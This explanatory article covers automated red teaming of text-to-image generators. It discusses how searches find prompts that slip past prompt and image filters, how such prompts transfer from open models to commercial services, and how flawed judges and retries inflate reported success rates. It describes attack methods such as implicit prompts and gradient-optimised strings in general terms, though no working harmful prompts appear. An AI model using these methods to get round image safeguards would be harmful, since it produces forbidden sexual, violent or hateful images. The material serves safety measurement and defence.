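# Transfer of automatically found unsafe prompts across text-to-image models

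## How image generators process a prompt and where they fail

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are open, so anyone can download their weights (the numbers learned in training) and run them on their own computer. Others, such as OpenAI's and Google's, are commercial services used through an app or a programming interface. Both kinds sometimes produce images that their makers forbid, including sexual, violent and hateful ones. Developers and outside researchers look for the prompts that produce these images, a practice known as red teaming. Automated red teaming uses software to search, which can try thousands of prompts where a person would try dozens.

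The search usually runs on an open model, which costs little and allows unlimited attempts. The generator on which the software finds a prompt is the source model. If the prompt also works on a different generator, the target model, it has transferred. Frequent transfer would make commercial services easier to attack, since an attacker could develop prompts on a free model first. Generators from different companies that fail on the same prompts also probably have something in common, and the candidates are the parts that turn a prompt into an image.

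### From prompt to picture

A harmless request, such as "a lighthouse keeper mending a lamp at dusk", may go through five stages in a deployed system. Not every system has all five, and the order of the early ones varies.

A language model may first rewrite the request. In 2023, ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed ones for DALL·E 3. Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation describes rewriting for FLUX.2 as an option called "caption upsampling", which the user switches on. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, sold as ChatGPT Images 2.0, has a "thinking mode" that can also search the web before generating an image. Rewriting a request for a lighthouse keeper may add a beard, a brass lamp and a storm outside the window. Such added detail could introduce something harmful that the user never mentioned. Rewriting can also remove harm, and OpenAI trained its thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe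 ones.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test using prompts the company designed to produce forbidden images. An automatic grader assessed each image by the consensus of ten judgements. By this measure, 685 of 3,112 images (22.0%) broke the rules in the ordinary mode, compared with 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) in thinking mode. Thinking mode complicates the study of transfer because the text that reaches the generator may no longer be the text that the search found.

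The prompt filter is a classifier that accepts or refuses a request before an image is generated. OpenAI checks the user's request first, and a second model then checks all text and images on their way into the generator. The lighthouse keeper prompt passes. Because a filter at this stage can use only the words, it can accept a harmful request phrased in innocent language or refuse a harmless one, such as a request for a medical diagram or a scene from military history.

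Next, a network called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that guide the drawing. Mizutani, Matano and colleagues (2025) describe the two older types of encoder, CLIP and T5, in *oboro*, a technical report on a Japanese image model. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it places a text close to the images it describes, so "a photo of a dog" is near photographs of dogs. T5 learned from text alone and handles grammar, spatial relations and spelling better. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) showed with Google's Imagen, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, that an encoder that had never processed an image could guide an image generator well. They kept T5 frozen, leaving its weights unchanged while they trained the image model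 around it. T5 and CLIP performed about equally on simple captions, but human raters preferred the images made with T5 on a harder set of 200 prompts.

A text encoder converts prompts into vectors and places them according to similarities it has learned, which may differ from dictionary meanings. A prompt with no objectionable words can therefore have a vector close to those of prompts full of them. Because the prompt filter checks the words while the generator works from the vectors, the filter can accept a prompt that the generator treats as a request for objectionable content.

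The generator itself is, in most open models, a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. To make the picture follow the prompt, Saharia and colleagues used a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture z twice, once with the text vectors c and once without them, and combines the two estimates:

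ε̃ = w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · ε(z)

When the weight w is 1, the estimate without text drops out of the formula. When w is above 1, the formula exaggerates the difference the text makes, and the picture follows the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion performs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands. In version 1.5, the compressed image has 64 × 64 points with four values each, and the final image has 512 × 512 pixels.

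Commercial services have partly moved away from diffusion models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and its successor, 4o image generation, as autoregressive. The newer model produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, inside the same network that handles the conversation.

Image generators of every design draw on associations in their training images. A prompt for a birthday party will probably produce a cake, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Harmful content can appear in the same way if it was often paired with an innocent phrase in the training data. Conversely, a model whose developers removed such images may produce something tame in response to a blunt request. Results also vary by chance because each picture starts from different noise, so a prompt that yields a harmful image once may yield a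 harmless one on the next try.

The image filter comes last and checks the finished picture before the user receives it. It can miss a harmful image or block a harmless one. OpenAI checked which of the 685 rule-breaking images this filter and the prompt filter would each have stopped. The image filter would have stopped 87.3% and the prompt filter 77.2%. Together they would have stopped 96.1%, leaving 27 images. If the two filters had erred independently, about 20 would have been left, so their misses overlap slightly more than chance would predict. In thinking mode the two filters together stopped a smaller share, 87.5%, presumably because rewriting had already dealt with the obvious cases. In either mode, about 99% of attempts ended without a harmful image getting past the filters.

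The subject of a hostile prompt affects whether the filters block it or the system draws a safe picture instead. When OpenAI later retested GPT-Image-2 as a baseline for its successor, the older model answered 75.2% of the hostile prompts with a safe picture, the filters blocked 23.1%, and 1.64% led to a harmful image that a user would have received (*ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*). Only 10.4% of sexual prompts ended in a safe picture, and the filters blocked 87.6%. For hateful prompts, the figures were 82.7% and 16.9%. A sexual prompt that transfers to this service therefore mainly has to get past the filters, while a hateful one mainly has to overcome the system's tendency to draw something harmless.

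Whoever runs an open model decides which filters to include, if any. "Stable Diffusion" may therefore mean the generator alone in one experiment and the generator with an image filter in another.

### Which models have which parts

The table lists the generators that matter most for the evidence on transfer. The information on the open models' encoders comes mainly from Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, and the information on the older training sets from Mizutani and colleagues. Labels such as ViT-L/14 identify an encoder's size and version. OpenCLIP is an independent reimplementation of CLIP, so CLIP and OpenCLIP encoders were trained by the same method but have different weights.

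| Model | Text encoder | Public information on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L/14 | A subset of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | A subset of LAION, filtered for adult content |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Undisclosed; Mizutani and colleagues report a presumption that it includes LAION |
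| Stable Diffusion 3 | The two encoders of XL, plus T5-XXL | Undisclosed |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | Kinds of source only; datasets undisclosed |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral 3; Qwen3 in the small "klein" version | Kinds of source only; datasets undisclosed |
| DALL·E 3 | T5 in the research versions that OpenAI described | General terms only; mostly machine-written captions |
| GPT-Image-2 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, apart from a general statement about OpenAI's models |
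| Nano Banana 2 | No separate encoder disclosed; the model builds on Gemini 3 Flash | Kinds of source only; datasets undisclosed |

One network, CLIP ViT-L/14, appears in four of the nine rows. Both Stable Diffusion 1.x, the most common source model, and FLUX.1, which a different company released two years later, use it. But CLIP supplies a smaller share of the text input in newer models. According to Shin and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium receives vectors for 77 tokens from its CLIP encoders and 256 from T5. FLUX.2 has no CLIP encoder. It gets its text vectors from a 24-billion-parameter model that processes both language and images, according to Black Forest Labs' launch announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025). Hugging Face describes FLUX.2 as a new model with a new architecture, trained from scratch, so its name is a poor guide to how much it inherited from FLUX.1.

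Less public information is available about the training data of newer models. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, published under a California law and last revised in June 2026, covers the whole FLUX family in a few sentences. It lists material from third parties, paid contractors, users and synthetic sources, but names no dataset. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX*, an independent entry on FLUX.2's openness, also records no list of data sources.

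Nano Banana 2 is the popular name of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. For its architecture and data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The Pro card lists broad categories of data: public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed material, data from users of Google's products and synthetic data. Google adds that it filters out pornographic and violent content case by case. OpenAI does not describe the encoder or the training data in its card for GPT-Image-2. In the card for version 2.5, OpenAI writes that its models learn from public internet data, partners' data and material from users and trainers, and that safety classifiers help reduce harmful content in this data.

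The rows for commercial models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, and *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) announces Google's successor to Nano Banana 2. Black Forest Labs has moved on to FLUX 3, and its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the fuller account of the data that European law required. A transfer rate for "DALL·E" or "Gemini" therefore means little without a version and a date.

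### How automated search works

Automated red teaming is usually a loop with three parts. A writer model, typically a language model, proposes a prompt. The generator draws a picture from it. An image judge (a classifier or another model) scores the picture for harm. The writer then receives the score and proposes another prompt. If p is a prompt and s its score, each round computes

s₁ = J(G(p₁)), then p₂ = W(p₁, s₁), then s₂ = J(G(p₂)), and so on,

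where W is the writer, G the generator with whatever filters surround it, and J the judge. After many rounds the researchers keep the prompts with high scores. Developers use automated methods on their own systems too: Google DeepMind lists automated red teaming among its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, as a supplement to human testers and fixed sets of prompts.

The loop rewards anything that raises the score. If the source model has a prompt filter, the search drifts towards prompts that this particular filter accepts. If it has none, blunt requests score well, so the loop doesn't push the writer to disguise them, and they may then be blocked by the first filter of a commercial service. Images that the judge wrongly marks as unsafe also count as successes. A prompt can also enter the collection through a lucky draw of the starting noise and then fail on a second try, even on the same model.

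The prompts found by such searches, or written by hand for comparison, can be explicit or implicit. An explicit prompt asks for harmful content in plain words. An implicit prompt reads as harmless but yields a harmful image because the generator adds details the text left out, just as it might add a cake to a picture of a birthday party. The boundary depends on the reader, since some people will recognize a euphemism that others find innocent.

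To produce a gradient-optimised string, software uses the source model's own weights, rather than a language model's suggestions, to calculate which changes to the text would bring its vectors closer to a chosen target. The result often looks like gibberish to a person. Because the method needs access to the weights, it works directly only on open models, and these strings can affect a closed service only by transfer. They also have the least obvious reason to transfer of any type of prompt, because the software fitted them to the numbers inside one encoder, whereas an explicit prompt has the same meaning whichever model receives it.

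### What could make a prompt transfer

There are four main candidates for the cause of transfer, and they predict different things.

If prompts transfer because models share a text encoder, they should transfer best between models with the same encoder, and the pattern should be clearest for gradient-optimised strings. Replacing only the encoder should remove this advantage.

Similar training data could cause prompts to transfer between models with quite different encoders. Two generators trained on the same web images may have learned the same unwanted associations. If so, implicit prompts should transfer well between them, and less well to a model whose developers cleaned the data.

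Similar filters would explain why the same prompts get past the checks of different services, but not why the generators then produce harmful images. Researchers can isolate the filters' effect by switching them off, which outsiders can do on open models but not on commercial ones.

The remaining possible explanation for transfer does not require the models to share any component. Some prompts plainly describe a harmful picture, and any competent generator will draw it unless a safeguard intervenes. This kind of transfer should increase as models get better at following instructions. As a control, researchers can run ordinary, unoptimised prompts about the same subjects on the target model. If those succeed about as often as the transferred prompts, the search has not uncovered a weakness common to the models.

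These causes are hard to separate in practice. Stable Diffusion 1.x and XL share an encoder and quite possibly much of their training data, so a high transfer rate between them supports two explanations, or three if the prompts were explicit. Less closely related pairs are more informative. Stable Diffusion 1.x and FLUX.1 contain the same CLIP encoder but come from different companies, although their training data may also overlap, since FLUX's is secret. Two FLUX.2 models come closer to a controlled comparison. Black Forest Labs announced the small klein version as a distillation of the FLUX.2 base model, meaning that the larger model served as its teacher, but klein uses Qwen3 as its encoder while the main version uses Mistral 3. If prompts failed to transfer between those two, that would be evidence for the encoder and against training data as the main cause, although the difference in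 size could also explain the failure.

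## What a transfer rate measures

The transfer rate is the share of prompts successful on the source model that also succeed on the target model. As a probability it is

T = P(success on target | success on source),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts on an open model and 200 of them yield an image that the judge scores as harmful. Researchers then run those 200 on a second model, and 80 succeed there too. The transfer rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, calculated it this way, so every model in their results scores 100% against itself.

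The attack success rate is the share of all tried prompts that yield an image judged harmful, under a stated number of attempts. In this example, it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, on the source model. The rate on the target model is unknown because nobody tested it with the 800 prompts that failed on the source, and some might have worked.

The bypass rate is the share of prompts for which the service returns an image, harmful or not. It is easy to measure on a commercial service, since the experimenter only has to note whether an image came back. It is also higher than the attack success rate, sometimes by a lot. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026), which presents a search method called ADVPIE, reports a similar measure, the share of prompts that pass a text filter. In one test on a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion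 2.1, 54.83% of the prompts passed, but only 37.67% both passed and produced an image that the automatic judge counted as harmful. Nearly a third of the prompts that passed therefore failed to produce an image judged harmful.

### Three experiments called transfer

The formula is for experiments that give both models exactly the same prompt. Researchers also say that a method transfers, or "generalizes", when they reuse a trained prompt writer on a new target model or rerun the whole search on that model.

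In *ART*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to write harmless-looking prompts and another to inspect each picture and suggest changes. They note that both models work with other image generators without modification. The prompts for a new generator may be entirely new, so success there shows that the first model writes effective prompts, which it may have been able to do before fine-tuning.

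Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, ran a test that distinguishes the two possibilities. They trained a prompt writer on results from a local system, FLUX.2 klein with OpenAI's moderation filter around it, and its attack success rate on that system rose from 3.91% to 6.82%. On DALL·E 3, the trained writer scored 5.35%, which could be mistaken for transfer without the untrained writer's score of 6.19% for comparison. The training helped on the local system but apparently not on others.

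Rerunning the whole search on another generator measures attack success again, not transfer. Ma and colleagues ran ADVPIE against a paid service, the Stable Diffusion API, and reached an attack success rate of 50.45% under one of their automatic judges. They rightly conclude that the method generalizes well, but the search could learn from the service's own responses, so no prompt found on one generator had to work on another. The method could score highly on two generators with completely unrelated weaknesses.

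Some comparisons mix the types. Li and colleagues tested ART on FLUX.1-dev, a model new to ART, and compared the results with those for prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of harmless-looking prompts crowdsourced by a Google project. Among prompts that passed the text detectors, 61.42% of the crowdsourced ones succeeded, compared with 65.22% to 83.93% of ART's, depending on the category of harm. Li and colleagues infer that ART generalizes better. However, the crowdsourced prompts were fixed in advance, whereas ART wrote new ones using feedback from FLUX's pictures, which may explain some of its lead.

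The same-prompt experiment gives the most direct evidence about shared causes, because only the prompt moves from one model to the other.

### Why the rate needs a baseline

Suppose that 50% of the prompts found on an open model also succeed on a commercial generator. On its own, this looks like strong evidence of a common weakness. As a control, the researchers then run ordinary prompts on the same theme on the commercial generator, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, and 45% succeed. If B is this baseline, the search has added

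T − B = 50% − 45% = 5 percentage points.

Even the five-point difference could be due to chance. With 100 prompts in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +19 points, but with 1,000 in each group it runs from about +1 to +9 points.

Another useful comparison group is the prompts that failed on the source model, which a search produces in large numbers and usually discards. If 45% of those also succeed on the target, then a prompt's success on the source is little help in predicting its success on the target. This comparison tests whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, so it bears more directly on shared causes than a comparison with ordinary prompts, which tests whether the search was worth the trouble. The best design would include both groups.

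Research on language models provides an example of a neglected baseline. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 plain requests from a large comparison of attack methods and sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat. They drew 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes the output very random, and counted a request as successful if any response was. By this measure, 83% of the plain requests succeeded. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model with a similar number of tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but the sophisticated attacks may have achieved little more than repeating the plain requests did.

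*ART* includes a control that used 255 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each caption that passed the text detectors, Li and colleagues generated five images and counted a success if an image detector flagged any of them. Sixteen of the 255 captions (6.27%) were successes. Under the same rule, ART's own prompts averaged 56.25% across seven categories of harm.

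The captions show roughly how often this procedure reports a success when nobody is looking for one. Li and colleagues attribute these successes mainly to detectors that are sensitive to anything negative in a picture. The captions are a weak baseline for the search, though, because ART's prompts were about themes such as violence and self-harm and the captions weren't. The gap of 50 points therefore combines the effect of the theme with the effect of the search, and a person who asked in plain words for a ruined battlefield would probably also beat the captions' 6.27%. The stronger of the two other automated methods in the same test, Curiosity, scored 44.31%, 12 points below ART. All of these figures are attack success rates on the model under test. A transfer experiment would need the same kind of control on the target model.

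### Repeats, retries and luck

A search that has found a successful prompt tends to produce it again. Suppose a list of 100 successful prompts contains one prompt 60 times and 40 others once each. If the repeated prompt and 10 of the others work on the target model, the transfer rate is 70% when every entry is counted, but 27% (11 out of 41) when each distinct prompt is counted once. In one run of FLIRT, only 3.9% of the prompts were unique. Near-copies cause the same problem and are harder to remove, because someone has to decide how different two prompts must be to count as distinct.

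The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each image from a prompt has a probability p of being harmful, then the probability of at least one harmful image in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 20%, a prompt has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 67% chance in five. *RISE* and the main tests by Ma and colleagues allow three images per prompt, and *ART* allows five. Chouldechova and colleagues found a much more extreme case in the language-model literature. One method had scored 89% against a rival's 31%, but its score counted a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the rival had a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

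The average success rate on a single attempt isn't enough to work out the rate over several attempts. For example, two sets of prompts could both succeed 20% of the time on a single attempt. If every prompt in the first set has a 20% chance, five attempts raise that set's rate to 67%. If a fifth of the prompts in the second set always work and the rest never do, its rate stays at 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar when they made a language model's output more random. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for 49 attempts climbed because many prompts went from no chance of success to a small one. To compare two generators fairly, researchers would have to publish the result of every attempt.

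Retries also make it more likely that a mistake by the judge counts as a success. In the caption test, the detectors raised 24 flags over 1,240 images, so at most 1.9% of the images were flagged. But 6.45% of the captions that passed the text detectors counted as successes, because each had five chances to set off a detector.

A search that keeps every prompt that has worked once will keep some that worked by luck. Suppose it tries 1,000 prompts with one image each. A hundred are strong and work 80% of the time, and the other 900 are weak and work 5% of the time. The search will keep about 80 strong prompts and 45 weak ones. If the researchers rerun these 125 on the same model with fresh noise, about 66 will succeed, or 53%. A target identical to the source would show this same transfer rate of 53%. If a different target shows 40%, that is three quarters of the highest rate one could expect.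 A reader who assumes a ceiling of 100% will underestimate how much the models have in common.

Generating new images on the source model and keeping only the prompts that work again removes most of the prompts that first worked by chance. Li and colleagues regenerated the images for all of ART's prompts with new random seeds before scoring them. Picking prompts by hand for a demonstration increases the share that worked by chance. *ART*'s case studies on commercial services show only selected pictures, so they don't provide a transfer rate.

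### What an automatic judge does to the rate

The calculations so far mostly assume that the judge correctly identifies harmful images. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked several popular image judges against human labels for about 1,300 images, which came from several generators and covered several categories of harm. They counted an image as a violation only if people labelled it as explicit, leaving out borderline cases. The labellers were members of the research team. Their agreement on nudity was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was lower on the other subjects.

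Recall is the share of real violations that a judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. The table gives some of the results for nudity. NudeNet is a small nudity detector, and InternVL2 is a general model that processes images and text.

| Generator | Violations among labelled images | NudeNet recall | InternVL2 recall | InternVL2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
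| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | 12% | 88% | 19% |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 8% | 79% | 35% |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 55% | 83% | 70% |

NudeNet missed nearly all violations on DALL·E 3. If every prompt that produced a violation on Leonardo.ai, another commercial generator, also produced one on DALL·E 3, the true transfer rate would be 100%, but a researcher who relied on NudeNet would report about 8%.

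InternVL2, by contrast, flags too many images as unsafe. Suppose a paper uses it to judge images from Nano Banana Pro and reports a success rate of 30%. If only 19% of the flagged images are real violations, the confirmed rate is 0.30 × 0.19, or 5.7%. Adding the violations that InternVL2 missed raises the rate to about 6.5%.

That calculation assumes that the judge's precision carries over from the labelled images to the paper's images, which is doubtful, since precision depends on how common violations are. Let θ be the true share of violations, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless images that the judge flags. Then

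share flagged = r·θ + f·(1 − θ), and precision = r·θ / (r·θ + f·(1 − θ)).

Suppose a fairly good judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If half of all images are violations, it flags 50% of them and 90% of its flags are right. If 10% are violations, it flags 18% and half of its flags are right. If 1% are violations, it still flags 10.8%, but only about 8% of its flags are right. The judge's error rates are the same in all three cases, but as violations become rarer, false alarms on harmless images make up more of its flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule that, for rare violations, the relative error grows with f/θ, the false-alarm rate divided by the true violation rate, and recall matters much less.

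This complicates transfer experiments, which typically go from a permissive source, where violations are common, to a guarded target, where they are rare. A judge that is reliable on the source may be nearly useless on the target. In the table, InternVL2's precision rises from 19% to 70% as the share of violations rises from 16% to 53%. The base rate explains most of that rise, but the published figures imply that InternVL2 also wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless images from Leonardo.ai (about 40%) than of those from Nano Banana Pro (about 71%).

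A false-alarm rate of 71% also shows how unusual the labelled images were. Kharlapenko and colleagues drew them from their own attack runs and deliberately included many that their main judge had scored highly. InternVL2 could not produce a rate as low as 30% on images like these, since it flags 71% of even the harmless ones. A paper that reported 30% must have used tamer images, and human labels of those images would be needed to find the judge's precision. The caption test in *ART* has the reverse problem. Detectors that rarely flag everyday scenes may flag many harmless pictures of people in swimwear, so a control on another theme can make a judge look more accurate than it is.

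If researchers know r and f, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

For the judge above, a flagged share of 18% gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 10%, which is the correct share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Epidemiologists developed it in the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. The paper adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. In one of its examples, narrowing the interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction works badly when r and f are close together. For InternVL2 on Nano Banana Pro, the difference is about 0.17, so the correction multiplies any error in the flagged share by about six.

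The correction also needs separate values of r and f for each generator. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *ART* counts an image as harmful if any of its six detectors flags it, so the least discriminating detector has the most influence. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested some of these detectors on nudity from DALL·E 3, one had 100% recall and 28% precision. Violations made up 28% of that sample, so the detector must have flagged nearly every image. Another detector found no violations.

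To solve this, Kharlapenko and colleagues calibrated an automatic judge, setting its criteria and threshold against human labels. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a strict written definition of each violation and chose the score above which an image counts as a violation. On nudity from DALL·E 3, this judge had 67% precision and 70% recall, far more balanced than the older judges. But in the final stage of their own attack on DALL·E 3, it scored 24.44% of the prompts as successes, while people confirmed only 13.33%. For their main claims, they therefore count only violations that people confirmed. By this standard, the rates for several earlier methods fell to zero or close to it.

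### When people do the judging

Ma and colleagues found that ADVPIE's success rate on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, varied widely with the judge. It was 58.71% with Gemma 3, a small open model, and 49.64% with LLaVA Guard, which is built to check images for safety. It was 1.21% with Google's SafeSearch, which covers a narrower range of content, mainly sexual and violent.

Three trained annotators then reviewed 220 prompt-image pairs for each method and generator. For ADVPIE on FLUX, the success rate was 2% if all three had to see a success, 11% if two were enough, and 37% if one was enough. Although the annotators had discussed practice examples beforehand to settle on a common standard, only one of the three saw a success in about a quarter of these pairs.

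The automatic rate of 58.71% and the annotators' 11% measure different things. The annotators counted a pair as a success only if they found the image harmful and the prompt benign. The automatic test checked the prompt only with OpenAI's moderation tool, which may be more lenient than a person. It also counted a prompt as successful if any of three images was harmful, while the annotators judged single pairs. Ma and colleagues don't say how they chose the pairs. If they drew them from all of the prompts, 11% is a success rate. If they drew them only from prompts that the automatic judge had already passed, 11% is closer to a precision, and the confirmed rate would be nearer 6%. The automatic figure is probably several times too high by a majority standard, but the study doesn't show how many times.

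Gemma's rates put the methods in nearly the same order on FLUX as the annotators' did, although the rates themselves differed widely. By majority, the annotators' rates were 11% for ADVPIE, 5.5% for ART, 5% for FLIRT and 1% for a fourth method, Groot. Gemma's were 58.71%, 43.82%, 49.34% and 24.33%. A poor judge can still rank methods correctly on one generator if it makes similar mistakes about all of them. But a transfer rate compares two generators, and NudeNet's recall of 55% on one and 8% on another is reason to expect a judge's mistakes to differ between them.

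## Transfer tests between open models

Most published transfer tests between open models compare versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different safeguards. A few try prompts from that model on newer ones.

### One model at five settings

In *FLIRT*, a small language model, GPT-Neo, receives an instruction and four example prompts, initially written by people, and writes a new prompt. NudeNet and Q16, which detects inappropriate images in general, then score the image generated from that prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the weakest example, it replaces that example, so the examples become more effective as the search goes on. Each search lasts 1,000 rounds.

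Mehrabi and colleagues ran this search separately on plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Safe Stable Diffusion at four strengths. They then tried the successful prompts from each version on the other four. The table gives the transfer rates in percent.

| Tried on | Found on plain | Found on weak | Found on medium | Found on strong | Found on max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 91.1 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 86.7 |
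| Weak | 93.8 | – | 95.2 | 99.3 | 84.2 |
| Medium | 84.6 | 78.3 | – | 97.9 | 73.5 |
| Strong | 72.1 | 65.5 | 74.9 | – | 62.7 |
| Max | 54.7 | 50.2 | 55.8 | 55.6 | – |

These rates are high, but the five versions are hardly separate models. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe how Safe Stable Diffusion works. It retrains neither the text encoder nor the generator. At each step the model makes its usual two estimates of the noise, with and without the prompt, and a third from a written description of unsafe subjects. It uses the third to calculate a correction, γ:

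ε̃ = ε(z) + w · (ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ)

Without the correction γ, this is the ordinary guidance formula. The correction points towards the unsafe subjects, so subtracting it moves the picture away from them. It is zero for the parts of the estimate where the prompt isn't pulling the picture towards those subjects. The four strengths differ in how readily the correction switches on, how large it becomes and how many steps pass before it starts.

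All five versions therefore have the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.x, and the table compares different strengths of one defence. It can show how well prompts survive as the defence gets stronger, but not whether independently trained models have the same weaknesses.

In the table, 54.7% of the prompts found on the plain model worked on max, while 86.7% of those found on max worked on the plain model. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that more robust models are harder to transfer to. Arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose the same 1,000 prompts go to both versions, and 900 succeed on plain, 400 on max and 360 on both. The transfer rate is 360 out of 900 (40%) from plain to max and 360 out of 400 (90%) from max to plain. But in this example success on one version doesn't make success on the other more likely, since 40% of all the prompts succeed on max and 90% on plain. A high transfer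 rate to a model that is easy to attack is therefore weak evidence that the two models share a weakness.

The actual searches produced different prompts for each version, so the arithmetic doesn't apply exactly, but the success rates on each version are still useful for comparison. The transfer test used only one of three sets of starting examples. With that set, the search succeeded with 93.2% of its prompts on the plain model and 36.2% on max. The 86.7% transfer rate from max to plain is slightly lower than the 93.2% rate for prompts written against plain.

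The 54.7% rate from plain to max is more informative. An older automated method, which Mehrabi and colleagues ran for comparison, succeeded on max with only 14.1% of its prompts, averaged over the three starting sets. Transferred prompts also did better than the prompts *FLIRT* found by searching on max directly. If 93.2% of the prompts written against the plain model succeeded there, and 54.7% of those also succeeded on max, then at least 51% of all the prompts from that search would work on max, compared with 36.2% for the direct search. Presumably the search quickly finds good examples to build on when it runs on the plain model, but finds few on max.

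All of these figures are less certain because some prompts were repeated. Averaged over the three starting sets, only 38.1% of the prompts written against the strong version and 30.8% of those written against medium were unique. The 99.4% in the table may therefore reflect a few very reliable prompts. The prompts written against max varied much more, with 88.8% unique, which may be one reason they transferred less well than those written against strong.

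The wording of the prompts also changed with the defence. Perspective, an automatic detector of abusive text, rated 82.7% of the prompts written against the plain model as toxic, but only 1.2% of those written against strong. The search may have moved from explicit to implicit prompts, or it may be that the most repeated prompt just happens to describe something violent in neutral words, which a detector of abuse may not flag. The two groups did about equally well on max, at 54.7% and 55.6%.

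### Four different defences

Later tests compare defences that work in different ways. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, present a search called ICER, in which a language model rewrites existing prompts with earlier successes as examples. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, trained a language model to add short endings to existing prompts. Both teams tested transfer among the same four defences, all built on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

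- Safe Stable Diffusion at max steers the picture during generation and leaves every weight unchanged.
- ESD retrains the denoising network, the part that removes noise from the picture, to erase a concept.
- Receler adds small trained modules to the denoising network for the same purpose.
- AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, using hostile prompts during the training to make the erasure more robust.

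The next table gives transfer rates for nudity, in percent, with Chin and colleagues' figure first in each cell and Liu and colleagues' second.

| Tried on | Found on ESD | Found on Safe SD max | Found on Receler | Found on AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | 45.8 / 44.0 | 39.7 / 45.2 | 34.1 / 63.9 |
| Safe SD max | 53.7 / 59.4 | – | 49.6 / 72.6 | 45.5 / 77.1 |
| Receler | 32.3 / 41.5 | 30.6 / 39.7 | – | 25.0 / 70.5 |
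| AdvUnlearn | 17.3 / 9.8 | 21.8 / 11.4 | 13.5 / 11.0 | – |

These rates are mostly well below those in *FLIRT*, even though the underlying model is the same. Defences that work differently seem to block different prompts. But the studies also differ in method. Chin and colleagues counted only distinct cases, so repeats did not inflate their rates. They also required each new picture to resemble the one from the original prompt, while *FLIRT* accepted any picture that either judge flagged.

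Safe Stable Diffusion max was the easiest target for nudity in both studies. In Chin and colleagues' tests, between 45.5% and 53.7% of the prompts found on the other models worked on it. For violence, ESD was the easiest target, with rates of 40.2% to 62.8%, compared with 34.2% to 45.0% for max. A defence can be relatively weak on one subject and stronger on another, so a rate for nudity doesn't show how well it blocks harmful content in general.

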